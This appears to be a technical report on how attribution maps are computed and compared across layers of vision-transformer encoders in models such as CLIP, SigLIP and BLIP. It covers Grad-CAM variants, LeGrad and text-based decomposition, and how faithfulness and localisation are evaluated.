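# Attribution maps across the layers of a vision encoder in vision-language models

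## How a vision encoder works and what an attribution map shows

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Some score how well a caption fits an image, and others answer questions about an image in full sentences. Both kinds usually contain a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder is almost always a vision transformer, a stack of a dozen or more layers of identical design. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is a heatmap that shows how much each position in the image contributes to a chosen score, such as the match between the image and the word "dog". Researchers can compute a map at any layer of the encoder, and they often compare maps from early and late layers to find where in the stack the model forms a concept. How much this comparison can establish depends on how the encoder works and what the map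 measures.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a network design from machine translation to pieces of an image instead of words. Its Base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel photo into a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two lengths match by coincidence; the Large model's vectors have 1,024 numbers.) The encoder adds a learned position vector to every token because the sequence doesn't otherwise record where each patch came from. It also puts a [CLS] token at the front, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the whole picture as it passes through the layers, so 197 tokens enter the first of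 the 12 layers.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value, which are three different linear projections of the token's vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections. The second part, a small two-layer network called the MLP, processes each token separately.

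Neither part overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what is already there:

Z^l = Z^(l−1) + attention + MLP

Z^l stands for all the tokens after layer l, and the equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The input to the attention term is Z^(l−1), and the input to the MLP term is Z^(l−1) plus the attention term. A patch token after layer 8 of 12 is therefore its starting vector plus sixteen additions, eight from attention and eight from MLPs. Engineers call these running sums residual connections, and they make it possible to ask what a single layer added.

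Attention can link any two patches, however far apart. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already covered most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. By layer 10 of 12, a token that began as one square of the dog's ear will contain information from many other squares. In deep layers, some background tokens, called global tokens, come to hold information about the image as a whole.

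### From tokens to a score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs a vision encoder with a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. After the last layer, CLIP takes the [CLS] token and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the image's vector v. The text encoder turns a prompt into a vector t of the same length. The image-text score is the cosine of the angle between them:

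score = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

To classify the dog photo, a user scores it against "an image of a dog", "an image of a cat" and so on, and picks the prompt with the highest score. The scores don't use the 196 patch tokens that leave the last of the 12 layers. Patch tokens affect the scores only through information that passed from them into [CLS] in earlier steps.

SigLIP computes its score differently. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) designed it around a new training objective that treats every image-text pair separately, but its pooling matters more for attribution maps. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that CLIP's [CLS] token pools information through all the layers, whereas SigLIP pools once, after the last layer. SigLIP has no [CLS] token. Instead, an additional attention step compares a learned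 query vector with a key from each final patch token and uses the resulting weights to sum the corresponding values. A small MLP turns this sum into the image's vector. SigLIP's successor, introduced in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), keeps this architecture.

One argument for attention pooling was that it saves memory. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) explains that adding a [CLS] token to a 256-patch model makes 257 tokens, which the hardware used in the paper pads to a multiple of 128, increasing memory use by up to 50%. Accuracy was about the same with either method. The choice matters more for heatmaps, because SigLIP computes its score from all the final patch tokens, while CLIP uses only the final [CLS] token.

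Other vision-language models pass the patch tokens through a small connecting network to a language model, which processes them alongside the tokens of the user's text and writes an answer. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) calls these models adapter-based. Their final score is usually the probability of a word.

### Attention maps and attribution maps

Attention weights can be displayed directly as a heatmap. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) takes the weights from [CLS] to the 196 patch tokens in one head of one layer and arranges them in the 14 × 14 patch grid. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 such maps per image.

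An attention map of this kind isn't computed for a particular target, such as a prompt. CLIP's vision encoder never receives the prompt, so the attention map for a photo of a dog with a frisbee is the same whether the prompt is "dog" or "frisbee". *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls raw attention text-agnostic, along with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together. The attention weights also don't show what the values contained or whether any later layer used them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats an objection from earlier work that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions, so the output doesn't identify one pattern as the explanation. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) observed that raw attention tends to highlight a few intense spots, often in the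 background.

An attribution map traces a score back to positions. The most common tool for this is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes relative to a tiny change in one number in the network, with the others held fixed. If raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the numbers at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranked the pixels of an image this way because a pixel with a large gradient needs little change to move the class score a lot. Gradients describe the effect of small changes to the image, so they do not directly give the effect of removing an object such as a dog.

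Maps over single pixels tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives this as the reason for using Grad-CAM, which works from the features of a chosen layer. In a vision transformer, those features are the tokens. Each patch token has 768 numbers, each with its own gradient, so every method needs a rule for reducing them to one value per patch before arranging the values in a grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that the grid is only for display. A bright square in row 5, column 9 belongs to the token that started there, even though that token may since have taken in information from other patches.

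### Three maps that share a layer number

"The map at layer 6" can mean at least three different things, and papers do not always make clear which one they show.

A final-score map shows how the score at the end of the encoder depends on the tokens at layer l. It is computed from the gradient of that score with respect to each patch token z_i^l. The calculation includes all the layers after l, so the map covers every route by which a token at layer l can influence the score. Grad-CAM in its usual form is a final-score map. In CLIP, the final-score map at layer 12 of 12 is blank because the score does not depend on the final layer's patch tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the layer before it when they applied Grad-CAM to CLIP.

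To make an intermediate-score map, the researcher treats layer l as if it were the end of the encoder, pools that layer's tokens into a single vector, and takes the dot product of this vector with the prompt's vector to get a new score, s^l. The map shows which positions s^l depends on, and layers l + 1 to 12 don't affect it. LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues, uses this method, averaging all of a layer's tokens for CLIP-type models and applying the model's own pooling step for SigLIP.

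The direct-contribution map comes from the residual sum. CLIP's image vector is a projection of the final [CLS] token, and that token is its starting vector plus everything the layers added to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the attention additions further, by head and by patch. The part that patch i supplies through head h of layer l is

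c = P · α · W · z_i^(l−1)

where α is the attention weight from [CLS] to the patch, W is the head's learned transformation and P is the projection into the space that images and texts share. The dot product of c with the prompt's vector, summed over heads, gives one number per patch: how far layer l pushed the image towards "dog" with material from that square. This is the layer's direct effect. Its indirect effect, through later layers that read what it wrote into the tokens, is absent by design.

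Suppose that layer 6 of 12 adds information about fur texture to the tokens on the dog's back, and that attention in layer 11 moves it into [CLS]. The final-score map at layer 6 can be bright on the dog, since changing those tokens would change the final score. The direct-contribution map for layer 6 can be almost empty, because layer 6 itself added nothing about fur to [CLS]. The intermediate-score map could look like either, depending on whether the tokens at that depth happen to align with the vector for "dog". Training doesn't directly encourage this alignment, because CLIP's objective compares text only with the output of layer 12. The three maps could therefore support three different accounts of what layer 6 does, even for the same encoder and image.

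The example is invented, but direct and indirect effects also differ in real models. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their average over many images, CLIP's classification accuracy barely changed. A blank direct-contribution map at layer 6 of 12 is therefore expected, and it does not show that the layer has no effect on the output.

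Some methods are hybrids, such as Grad-ECLIP, which splits the score into a part for each layer, as a direct-contribution map does, and then uses gradients to weight the features. Wall and colleagues list six points within a transformer layer where features can be read for Grad-CAM, from the normalised input to the output after the MLP, and each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Two papers that both report "layer 6" may therefore show different heatmaps without contradicting each other.

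### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness and localisation are two separate measures of how good an attribution map is. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately the map's values reflect what the image regions contributed to the model's prediction. Localisation is how closely the map lines up with structures that a person has marked in the image, such as the outline of a bird.

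Faithfulness tests alter the image and measure how the model's performance changes. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out the 196 patches one at a time, first from highest to lowest attribution and then in the reverse order. If the map is faithful, performance falls quickly in the first run and holds up in the second, and the area between the two curves is the map's faithfulness score. Other tests start from an empty or blurred image and insert patches. Localisation tests need no further runs of the model. Kibria and Lafond, for example, measure the share of the map that falls on the background.

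Faithfulness and localisation can disagree, because the evidence a model uses may lie outside the region a person outlined. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example in brain scans, using a convolutional network, an older type of image model. The maps concentrated on the tumour at 4.2 times the chance rate for meningiomas, which have sharp edges, but at only 1.7 times for gliomas, although both take up similar areas. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the marked region. If the network relied on that swelling, a map that highlighted it would be faithful but would score lower on localisation. The opposite case, a map that localises well but is not fully faithful, occurs in CLIP. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIPSurgery covers the target object with almost uniform high values. It did well when they inserted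 pixels in the map's order and poorly when they deleted them, because a flat map doesn't show which parts of the object matter most.

Both tests have flaws. *HiLRP* (2026) points out that when objects are large and centred, almost any map that peaks near the middle scores well on localisation. It also notes that removing patches barely affects models that tolerate missing ones, which leaves the removal test little to measure. Papers also use the terms differently. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the overlap between maps and human annotations, which this report calls localisation. The same paper acknowledges that its maps, which count only direct contributions, may be less faithful than maps from gradients or perturbation.

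### The hypothesis behind comparing layers

Suppose the attribution map for the prompt "dog" is a formless scatter at layer 2 of 12 and covers the dog at layer 10. That change alone does not show that the concept formed between those layers. *VIGOR* (2026) makes a similar inference about models that generate text, but it measures attention, so its results do not directly support the same inference from attribution maps in a vision encoder. It reports that attention from concept words to the image is diffuse in early layers, settles on the relevant evidence in the middle and turns sparse near the end, and it suggests that alignment is best once the model has combined low-level features with their meaning.

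It is plausible that the concept of a dog forms between layers 2 and 10. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested 128 photos of 32 kinds of object and found that the objects' names became easier to read from the encoder's patch tokens at deeper layers. But inferring this from the maps is still a hypothesis, because the maps could differ for other reasons. The gradient at layer 2 of 12 has passed back through ten layers, compared with two for layer 10, and may be noisier for that reason alone. An intermediate score may be meaningless at layer 2 because the prompt's vector suits only the final output, even if the tokens already distinguish dogs from cats. Attention also mixes the tokens, so the same grid square may represent different content at the two layers. If the concept does form between them, methods that don't use heatmaps should find the change at the same depth, and interfering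 with the layers in between should impair the model's response to dogs in particular.

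## Grad-CAM computed at one chosen layer

Many of the heatmaps that researchers compare across layers come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers keep the image's layout as a grid. A vision transformer holds its information in tokens, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one has to decide what replaces the grid.

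### The original method

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Call channel k A^k, and its value in row i and column j A^k_ij. Grad-CAM starts from a class score y^c, such as the network's raw score for "dog", and gives each channel a weight by averaging the gradient over all Z positions:

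α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the channels using these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k )

Suppose one channel responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to brickwork and has a weight of −0.2. At a position on the dog's ear, where the channels have values of 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. On the wall behind the dog, where the values are 0 and 5, the total is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero in the map. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative totals because positions with negative totals probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the error in locating the main object of ImageNet photos rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

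Averaging the gradient loses no information if the network averages each final channel over all Z positions and passes the averages to a linear classifier with weights w_k, because the gradient is then w_k/Z at every position. If more computation follows the chosen layer, the gradient usually differs between positions, and a single weight per channel is an approximation.

Grad-CAM usually used the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and position, because deep layers respond to things like object parts, and the fully connected layers after it lose the spatial layout. When they tried shallower layers in AlexNet and VGG-16, localisation got steadily worse. In a 200-layer residual network, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar, with larger changes where the network reduced its spatial resolution.

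### The choices on a vision transformer

Wall and colleagues set out what a researcher must specify to make "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" unambiguous, including the layer and the tensor (an array of numbers) within that layer. The table lists the six tensors in their taxonomy, with their sizes in ViT-B/16.

| Label | Tensor | Size |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Normalised tokens entering attention | 197 × 768 |
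| F2 | Attention weights | 197 × 197 for each head |
| F3 | Output of each attention head | 197 × 64 for each head |
| F4 | Normalised tokens entering the MLP | 197 × 768 |
| F5 | Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 |
| F6 | Tokens after both additions | 197 × 768 |

F1 is a common choice, and the pytorch-grad-cam package uses it. At F1, the current layer's attention has not yet mixed the tokens, but every earlier layer's has, so at layer 8 of 12 the tokens have already been mixed seven times. F2 contains the attention weights between tokens and no image features. LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues, also takes gradients with respect to attention weights. F5 contains only what the MLP adds at this layer, whereas F6 contains the running sum, so their maps can differ even within one layer.

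The researcher must also choose where the weights come from. For F1, F4, F5 and F6, the 768 numbers in each token play the part of channels. One option is to average the gradient over the 196 patch tokens, as in the original formula:

α_k = (1/196) Σ_i ∂y/∂F_ik

The alternative is to use the gradient at the [CLS] token alone:

α_k = ∂y/∂F_CLS,k

With either set of weights, the value for patch i is ReLU(Σ_k α_k F_ik). The gradient averaged over patches measures how the score responds to changes in the patch tokens. The [CLS] gradient measures how the score responds to changes in [CLS], but the method uses it to weight the features of patch tokens, which are at other positions.

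Averaging gradients across patches is a riskier approximation here than in the simple convolutional case. Later attention layers may use one patch heavily and another barely at all, but Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights to both. A patch full of fur features could therefore appear bright even if no later layer used it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes HiResCAM as an attempt to improve faithfulness. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average, so the unused patch would get a value near zero.

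F2 and F3 have a separate version for each head, so the result also depends on whether the ReLU comes before or after the sum over heads. Suppose two heads give a patch scores of +3 and −2. Adding them before the ReLU gives 1, because the evidence against the class offsets some of the evidence for it. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3, because the ReLU sets the negative score to zero.

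The score itself also needs a definition. CLIP-ES, a segmentation method that Wall and colleagues analyse, doesn't use CLIP's raw score for a prompt. It first applies softmax across all the class prompts, which turns their scores into shares s_c that sum to one. If w_c is the weight that a channel would get from the raw score for class c, its new weight for "dog" is

s_dog × (w_dog − Σ_c s_c w_c)

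A channel that raises the scores for "dog" and every competing prompt equally gets a weight of zero. The map for "dog" therefore depends on which other prompts are in the list.

To display the result, the researcher discards the [CLS] entry, arranges the 196 remaining values in a 14 × 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photo and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. After rescaling, a map whose maximum was 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose maximum was 10, so readers can't compare brightness between layers.

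### Why maps from the last layer can be blank

The standard vision transformer, like CLIP, computes its score from the final [CLS] token alone, so for every patch i,

∂y/∂z_i^12 = 0

The same holds for several tensors earlier in the layer. The MLP and the normalisation before it work token by token, so a change to patch i at F4, F5 or F6 stays in patch i. The projection that combines the heads also works token by token, so a change to a patch's row of F3 does not reach [CLS] either. At layer 12 of 12, the patch gradients of F3, F4, F5 and F6 are therefore exactly zero.

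After the attention step in layer 12, the final layer, no more information can leave a patch. F1 supplies the keys and values that [CLS] attends to, so its patch gradients are generally not zero. In F2, the weights with which [CLS] attends to the patches affect the score, but the rows in which patches attend to other tokens do not. At layer 11, patch gradients can be non-zero in all six tensors, because layer 12 still attends to the patch tokens.

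If the gradients are all zero, their averages are zero, so every channel weight and the whole map are zero too. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank final-layer maps when they ran a standard ViT-B/16 on a photo of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. The maps are blank because of where the classifier takes its input, so they are not evidence that the last layer lacks information about the dog.

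MMPretrain's documentation page *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* advises against using the output of the last attention block in models that classify from [CLS]. Its example for a vision transformer uses "layers.11.ln1", which refers to F1 in layer 12 of 12 because the software counts from zero.

Weighting by the [CLS] gradient avoids a blank map because that gradient is usually not zero at F6 in layer 12 of 12, but the score doesn't depend on the patch tokens there. The map shows which patches contain features that would raise the score if they were in [CLS], so it measures resemblance rather than influence. Training also didn't directly push these tokens to be meaningful, since classifying from the class token leaves the last layer's other tokens untrained (Cheng et al., 2025). The map is therefore not a final-score map, though it may still cover the dog.

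The problem can go unnoticed in applied work. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) averages patch gradients at the MLP output of the last layer, F5. Its formulas would give a blank map if the classifier used only the [CLS] token, but a usable one if it averaged the patch tokens.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, took their transformer maps from the last layer's "layernorm_after" module. In the usual implementation this is F4, where patch gradients vanish if the classifier reads only [CLS]. To measure localisation, they counted the pixels in a hand-drawn mask, took the same number of the map's brightest pixels and recorded what share fell inside the mask. A random map would score about the share of the image that the mask covers. For ViT-B/16 the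 results were close to that level:

| Images | Average share covered by mask | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 data | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 31.3% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9% |

On the cats and dogs, Grad-CAM scored 45.8% for a pretrained convolutional network. The choice of F4 may explain part of the gap between this network and the transformer, but probably not all of it. Another measure in the study found positive values in the transformer's maps, so they were not blank. Integrated gradients, which works from the input pixels and doesn't require a choice of layer, also scored only slightly better than chance for the transformer on the same images, at 35.0%. Still, scores from maps taken at F4 are weak evidence about which parts of the image the transformer used.

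### What changes with SigLIP

Because SigLIP pools the final patch tokens instead of using [CLS], the gradients at F3 to F6 of its last layer no longer have to be zero. For one head of the pooling step, leaving out normalisation and a scaling constant, the gradient of the score s at patch token z_i is

∂s/∂z_i = a_i [ W_V g + ((v_i − p) · g) W_K q ]

Here a_i is the pooling weight of patch i, v_i is the patch's value, p is the weighted sum of all the values, q is the learned query, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to p. The matrices W_V and W_K produce the values and keys. The term with W_V describes the effect of changing the patch's value, and the term with W_K describes the effect of changing its weight.

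Both terms are multiplied by a_i, so a patch that gets almost no weight in the pooling step has almost no gradient. A SigLIP map from the last layer can therefore be informative, but the standard Grad-CAM average removes the differences in a_i by giving every patch the same channel weights. HiResCAM keeps these differences by multiplying each token by its own gradient. Weighting by the [CLS] gradient isn't possible in SigLIP.

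Changing CLIP's pooling can also give fuller maps. According to Wall and colleagues, the CLIP-ES paper compared the usual [CLS] vector with an average of the patch tokens. The average covered objects more completely, while [CLS] produced sharper maps that left parts out. The fuller coverage is useful for segmentation, but it is a weaker explanation of CLIP because CLIP doesn't compute its own score from that average.

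### Why middle layers often look better

In the terrier example, Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often localised the dog more plausibly than the last layer. Some other maps highlighted the surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the dog. In convolutional networks, by contrast, the deepest convolutional layer usually gave the best-looking map.

Two effects could produce a peak in the middle layers. Early tokens mostly contain simple features such as edges and colours, which occur on both the dog and the background. *What Helps—and What Hurts* reports a consistent result for a different attribution method on ViT-B/16, where combining all 12 layers instead of 8 reduced the overlap with outlined objects by 23%. Late tokens have been through many rounds of attention, so a token's position in the grid is a poorer guide to its content, and few routes to [CLS] remain.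 Middle layers may combine recognisable object features with fairly reliable positions. The zero gradients at the end of layer 12, the last layer, add to the contrast, even if the model's concepts don't change there.

Good localisation does not show that a map is faithful. A researcher who tries all 12 layers and keeps the best-looking map has selected for agreement with human expectations. Wall and colleagues did not test whether any of their maps were faithful.

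Selvaraju and colleagues tested the original method separately by covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how the network's score changed. Grad-CAM's values had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these changes, higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an earlier gradient method. A correlation of 0.254 is still low enough that Grad-CAM's values can differ considerably from the measured changes for individual patches.

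Grad-CAM results for transformers are hard to interpret when papers don't say which layer they used. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) removed pixels from images of blood cells, starting with those that Grad-CAM rated highest, and tracked the model's confidence. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.60 for a standard vision transformer and 0.27 for DINO, a transformer trained without labels. They concluded that DINO was easier to explain, but they identify the layer only as "a selected transformer layer". The gap might reflect the models themselves or how well that layer happened to suit each of them.

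The test can also change the ranking. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared explanations for four types of network that classify defects on silicon wafers. When they filled the removed areas with blur instead of zeros, the ranking of the network types reversed. They also tried RISE, which needs no choice of layer because it covers random parts of an image many times and records the model's output. With the zero fill, RISE scored about 0.1 on the removal test for all the networks, better than the 0.211 for attention rollout on a small vision transformer and the 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM on the other three. Researchers can use a map like this as a reference for comparing Grad-CAM at layer 6 of 12 with Grad-CAM at layer 10, instead of relying on which one looks better.

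### Maps for single words in BLIP

BLIP is a vision-language model that can predict whether a caption matches an image. For this task, its text side contains cross-attention layers, in which each word token attends to the image tokens. Wall and colleagues gave BLIP-base a picture with the caption "A dog on a white bed" and used its "match" score as the target. They computed a separate map for every word token at every cross-attention layer.

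For word j, image patch i and head h, let A^h_ji be the attention weight from the word to the patch. The method averages the gradient of the match score over all N patches to get one weight per head, and uses it to combine the heads' attention maps:

α_h,j = (1/N) Σ_i ∂y/∂A^h_ji

map_j(i) = ReLU( Σ_h α_h,j A^h_ji )

Attention weights are a natural choice for Grad-CAM because most other tensors in a cross-attention layer have one row per word, which can't be arranged into a picture. The maps changed with the word and the layer. Intermediate layers tended to produce more localised maps, while in later layers the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished.

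The cause is the same as in the vision encoder. When the model computes its match score from a text-side [CLS] token, the other word tokens have no effect on the score after the last attention step in which [CLS] attends to them. Their gradients approach zero, so the map for "dog" fades even if the model used the word earlier. Wall and colleagues describe a workaround that takes the head weights from the text-side [CLS] token and applies them to the chosen word's attention map. This makes the map visible again, but in the last layers it can again show attention that does not affect the score.

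The example covers one image and one caption, so it shows that the maps can vary this much but not how often they do. It also compares cross-attention layers rather than layers of the vision encoder. The cross-attention layers in such a model typically all read the same image tokens, which are the output of the encoder's last layer. A change in the "dog" map from one cross-attention layer to the next therefore reflects processing on the text side, and can't show where in the vision encoder the concept of a dog formed.

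## Scoring each layer against a text prompt

Grad-CAM produces a map for a single layer, which the researcher has to choose. Two methods built for CLIP-type models produce a map for every layer of the vision encoder, given a text prompt. One is LeGrad (Bousselham et al., preprint 2024, ICCV 2025). The other is the text-based decomposition by Gandelsman et al., which splits CLIP's final image vector into the parts that each layer added. Their results seem to differ on which layers matter. In larger models, LeGrad's maps improve as they include more layers, whereas the decomposition attributes most of the difference between image vectors to the last four attention layers.

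### How LeGrad makes a map for one layer

LeGrad produces intermediate-score maps. For layer l, it first averages all the tokens that leave the layer, which are the n patch tokens and [CLS]:

z̄^l = (1/(n+1)) Σ_i z_i^l

The layer's score is the dot product of this average with the prompt's vector:

s^l = z̄^l · t

CLIP's tokens and text vectors have different dimensions, so t here is the prompt's text vector mapped back through the projection P to the tokens' dimension.

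LeGrad then takes the gradient of s^l with respect to the layer's attention weights. Let A_hij be the weight with which token i attends to token j in head h. A positive gradient means that the layer's score would rise if token i attended more to token j. LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero and averages the results over all H heads and all n + 1 attending tokens:

E_j^l = (1/(H(n+1))) Σ_h Σ_i ReLU( ∂s^l/∂A_hij )

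Without the [CLS] entry, this leaves one value per patch, which is the map for layer l. The map for the whole encoder is the average over its L layers:

E_j = (1/L) Σ_l E_j^l

The method rescales the combined map to the range 0 to 1 only after this averaging, so layers with larger gradients contribute more to it.

A simplified version of the gradient makes its meaning clearer. Without the MLP and the normalisation steps, it is

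∂s^l/∂A_hij = (1/(n+1)) t · W_h z_j^(l−1)

where W_h is head h's learned transformation. The dot product measures how far the content of token j points towards the prompt once head h has transformed it. The same dot product occurs in the direct-contribution map. There, patch j adds α_hj (t · W_h z_j^(l−1)) to the final score through head h, where α_hj is the attention weight from [CLS] to the patch. LeGrad leaves that weight out.

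Suppose a patch on the dog's ear has a dot product of 3 and an attention weight of 0.01, while a patch of wall has a dot product of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4. LeGrad makes the ear six times as bright as the wall because it measures how much the score would rise if the head attended more to each patch. The direct-contribution map makes the wall brighter, at 0.2 against 0.03, because it measures what the head actually passed on from each patch, which is the dot product times the attention weight.

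This helps to explain why LeGrad's maps for CLIP mostly lack the bright background spots of raw attention. Bousselham and colleagues report that tokens with high attention weights but little relevant content have gradients close to zero. But LeGrad has a weakness, because its gradient is computed as if each attention weight could change alone. A token's attention weights must sum to one, so more weight for one patch means less for the rest. The wall patch gets a positive value even though moving attention from the ear to the wall would lower the score.

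For SigLIP, LeGrad applies the model's pooling step to the tokens that leave layer l and takes the dot product of the pooled vector with t. It then differentiates that product with respect to the pooling weights instead of the layer's attention weights. As a result, a map at layer 6 of 12, for example, describes the content of the tokens entering that layer in CLIP but of those leaving it in SigLIP.

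SigLIP also needed a correction because every attribution method that Bousselham and colleagues tried on it highlighted certain background regions regardless of the target. They made a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked the original map wherever the second exceeded 0.8.

### What the tests of LeGrad measured

Bousselham and colleagues tested localisation on 4,276 ImageNet photos with human-drawn outlines of the main object. They counted every position with a rescaled value above 0.5 as part of the object and compared the result with the outline. Their main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), where intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, LeGrad reached 58.7%. CheferCAM, which weights attention maps by their gradients, reached 47.5%, and the decomposition by Gandelsman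 and colleagues reached 40.3%. The comparison lists the decomposition as TextSpan, which is properly the name of an algorithm for labelling attention heads.

The 40.3% figure is a doubtful measure of the decomposition. Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 54.5% for it on the same benchmark, and *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1%.

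| Source of the figures for the decomposition | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 75.2% | 54.5% | 81.6% |
| Bousselham and colleagues | 73.0% | 40.3% | 81.4% |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | 76.8% | 57.1% | 82.9% |

The last column, mean average precision (mAP), depends on how a map ranks the pixels and needs no cut-off. It varies by 1.5 points, while mIoU varies by 17. The most likely explanation is that the three groups turned similar rankings into outlines in different ways. Gandelsman and colleagues, for instance, first subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class prompts. The groups may also have used different model sizes. LeGrad's own mAP was 82.5%, so its lead over the decomposition is small by this measure.

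The second localisation test used OpenImagesV7, whose 36,702 validation images have points labelled as on or off an object, covering 5,827 classes. LeGrad's lead was much larger on this test, but it nearly disappeared in a removal test on 50,000 ImageNet photos. For the removal test, the researchers blanked up to 90% of each image and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives the results for blanking the highest-rated regions first, so lower is better in the last two columns.

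| Model | OpenImagesV7 mIoU, LeGrad | OpenImagesV7 mIoU, decomposition | Removal, LeGrad | Removal, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 48.4 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 16.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 19.1 |

The two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other at every size when the lowest-rated regions were blanked first. The removal test uses only how a map ranks the regions, whereas the OpenImagesV7 test used the fixed cut-off of 0.5. A map with one intense spot does badly at that cut-off, because almost everything else falls below 0.5 after rescaling. LeGrad's smoother maps are more useful for outlining objects, but these results give little reason to think that they describe CLIP's use of the image more faithfully than the decomposition does. LeGrad's advantage over CheferCAM is clearer, since CheferCAM scored 17.7 on the removal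 test with ViT-B/16.

LeGrad can also use a target that isn't text, though the quality of the map is limited by the vector that represents the target. The model ImageBind places sounds and images in a shared vector space, and adding LeGrad raised its mIoU for locating the source of a sound from 18.1% to 38.9%. For spoken descriptions, mIoU rose only from 19.7% to 21.8%. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to ImageBind's training, which included sounds but no speech.

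Scoring every layer's own tokens improved the removal results more than setting negative gradients to zero with a ReLU. On ViT-L/14, a version that kept negative gradients and used only the last layer's features scored 20.8. Adding only the ReLU improved this to 20.0, scoring every layer without it gave 16.8, and the two together gave 15.2. Averaging over layers helped Grad-CAM much less, and its OpenImagesV7 result on ViT-B/16 improved only from 8.7 to 9.5. Bousselham and colleagues suspect that the sizes of the activations differ too much between layers for a plain average to work.

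### How many layers, and which ones

Bousselham and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the average. In the removal test that blanked the lowest-rated regions first, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more layers. On OpenImagesV7, all three models improved with more layers up to a point and then levelled off, with larger models needing more layers to reach that point. The individual maps for "a photo of a cat" fitted this pattern. The signal came mainly from the final layers in small models and partly from lower layers in large ones.

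The researchers concluded that larger models gather information into [CLS] over more layers. The test supports this only indirectly, because LeGrad's score averages all tokens and doesn't isolate [CLS]. The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because layers with small gradients barely change the average, so adding them does little harm even if their maps are meaningless.

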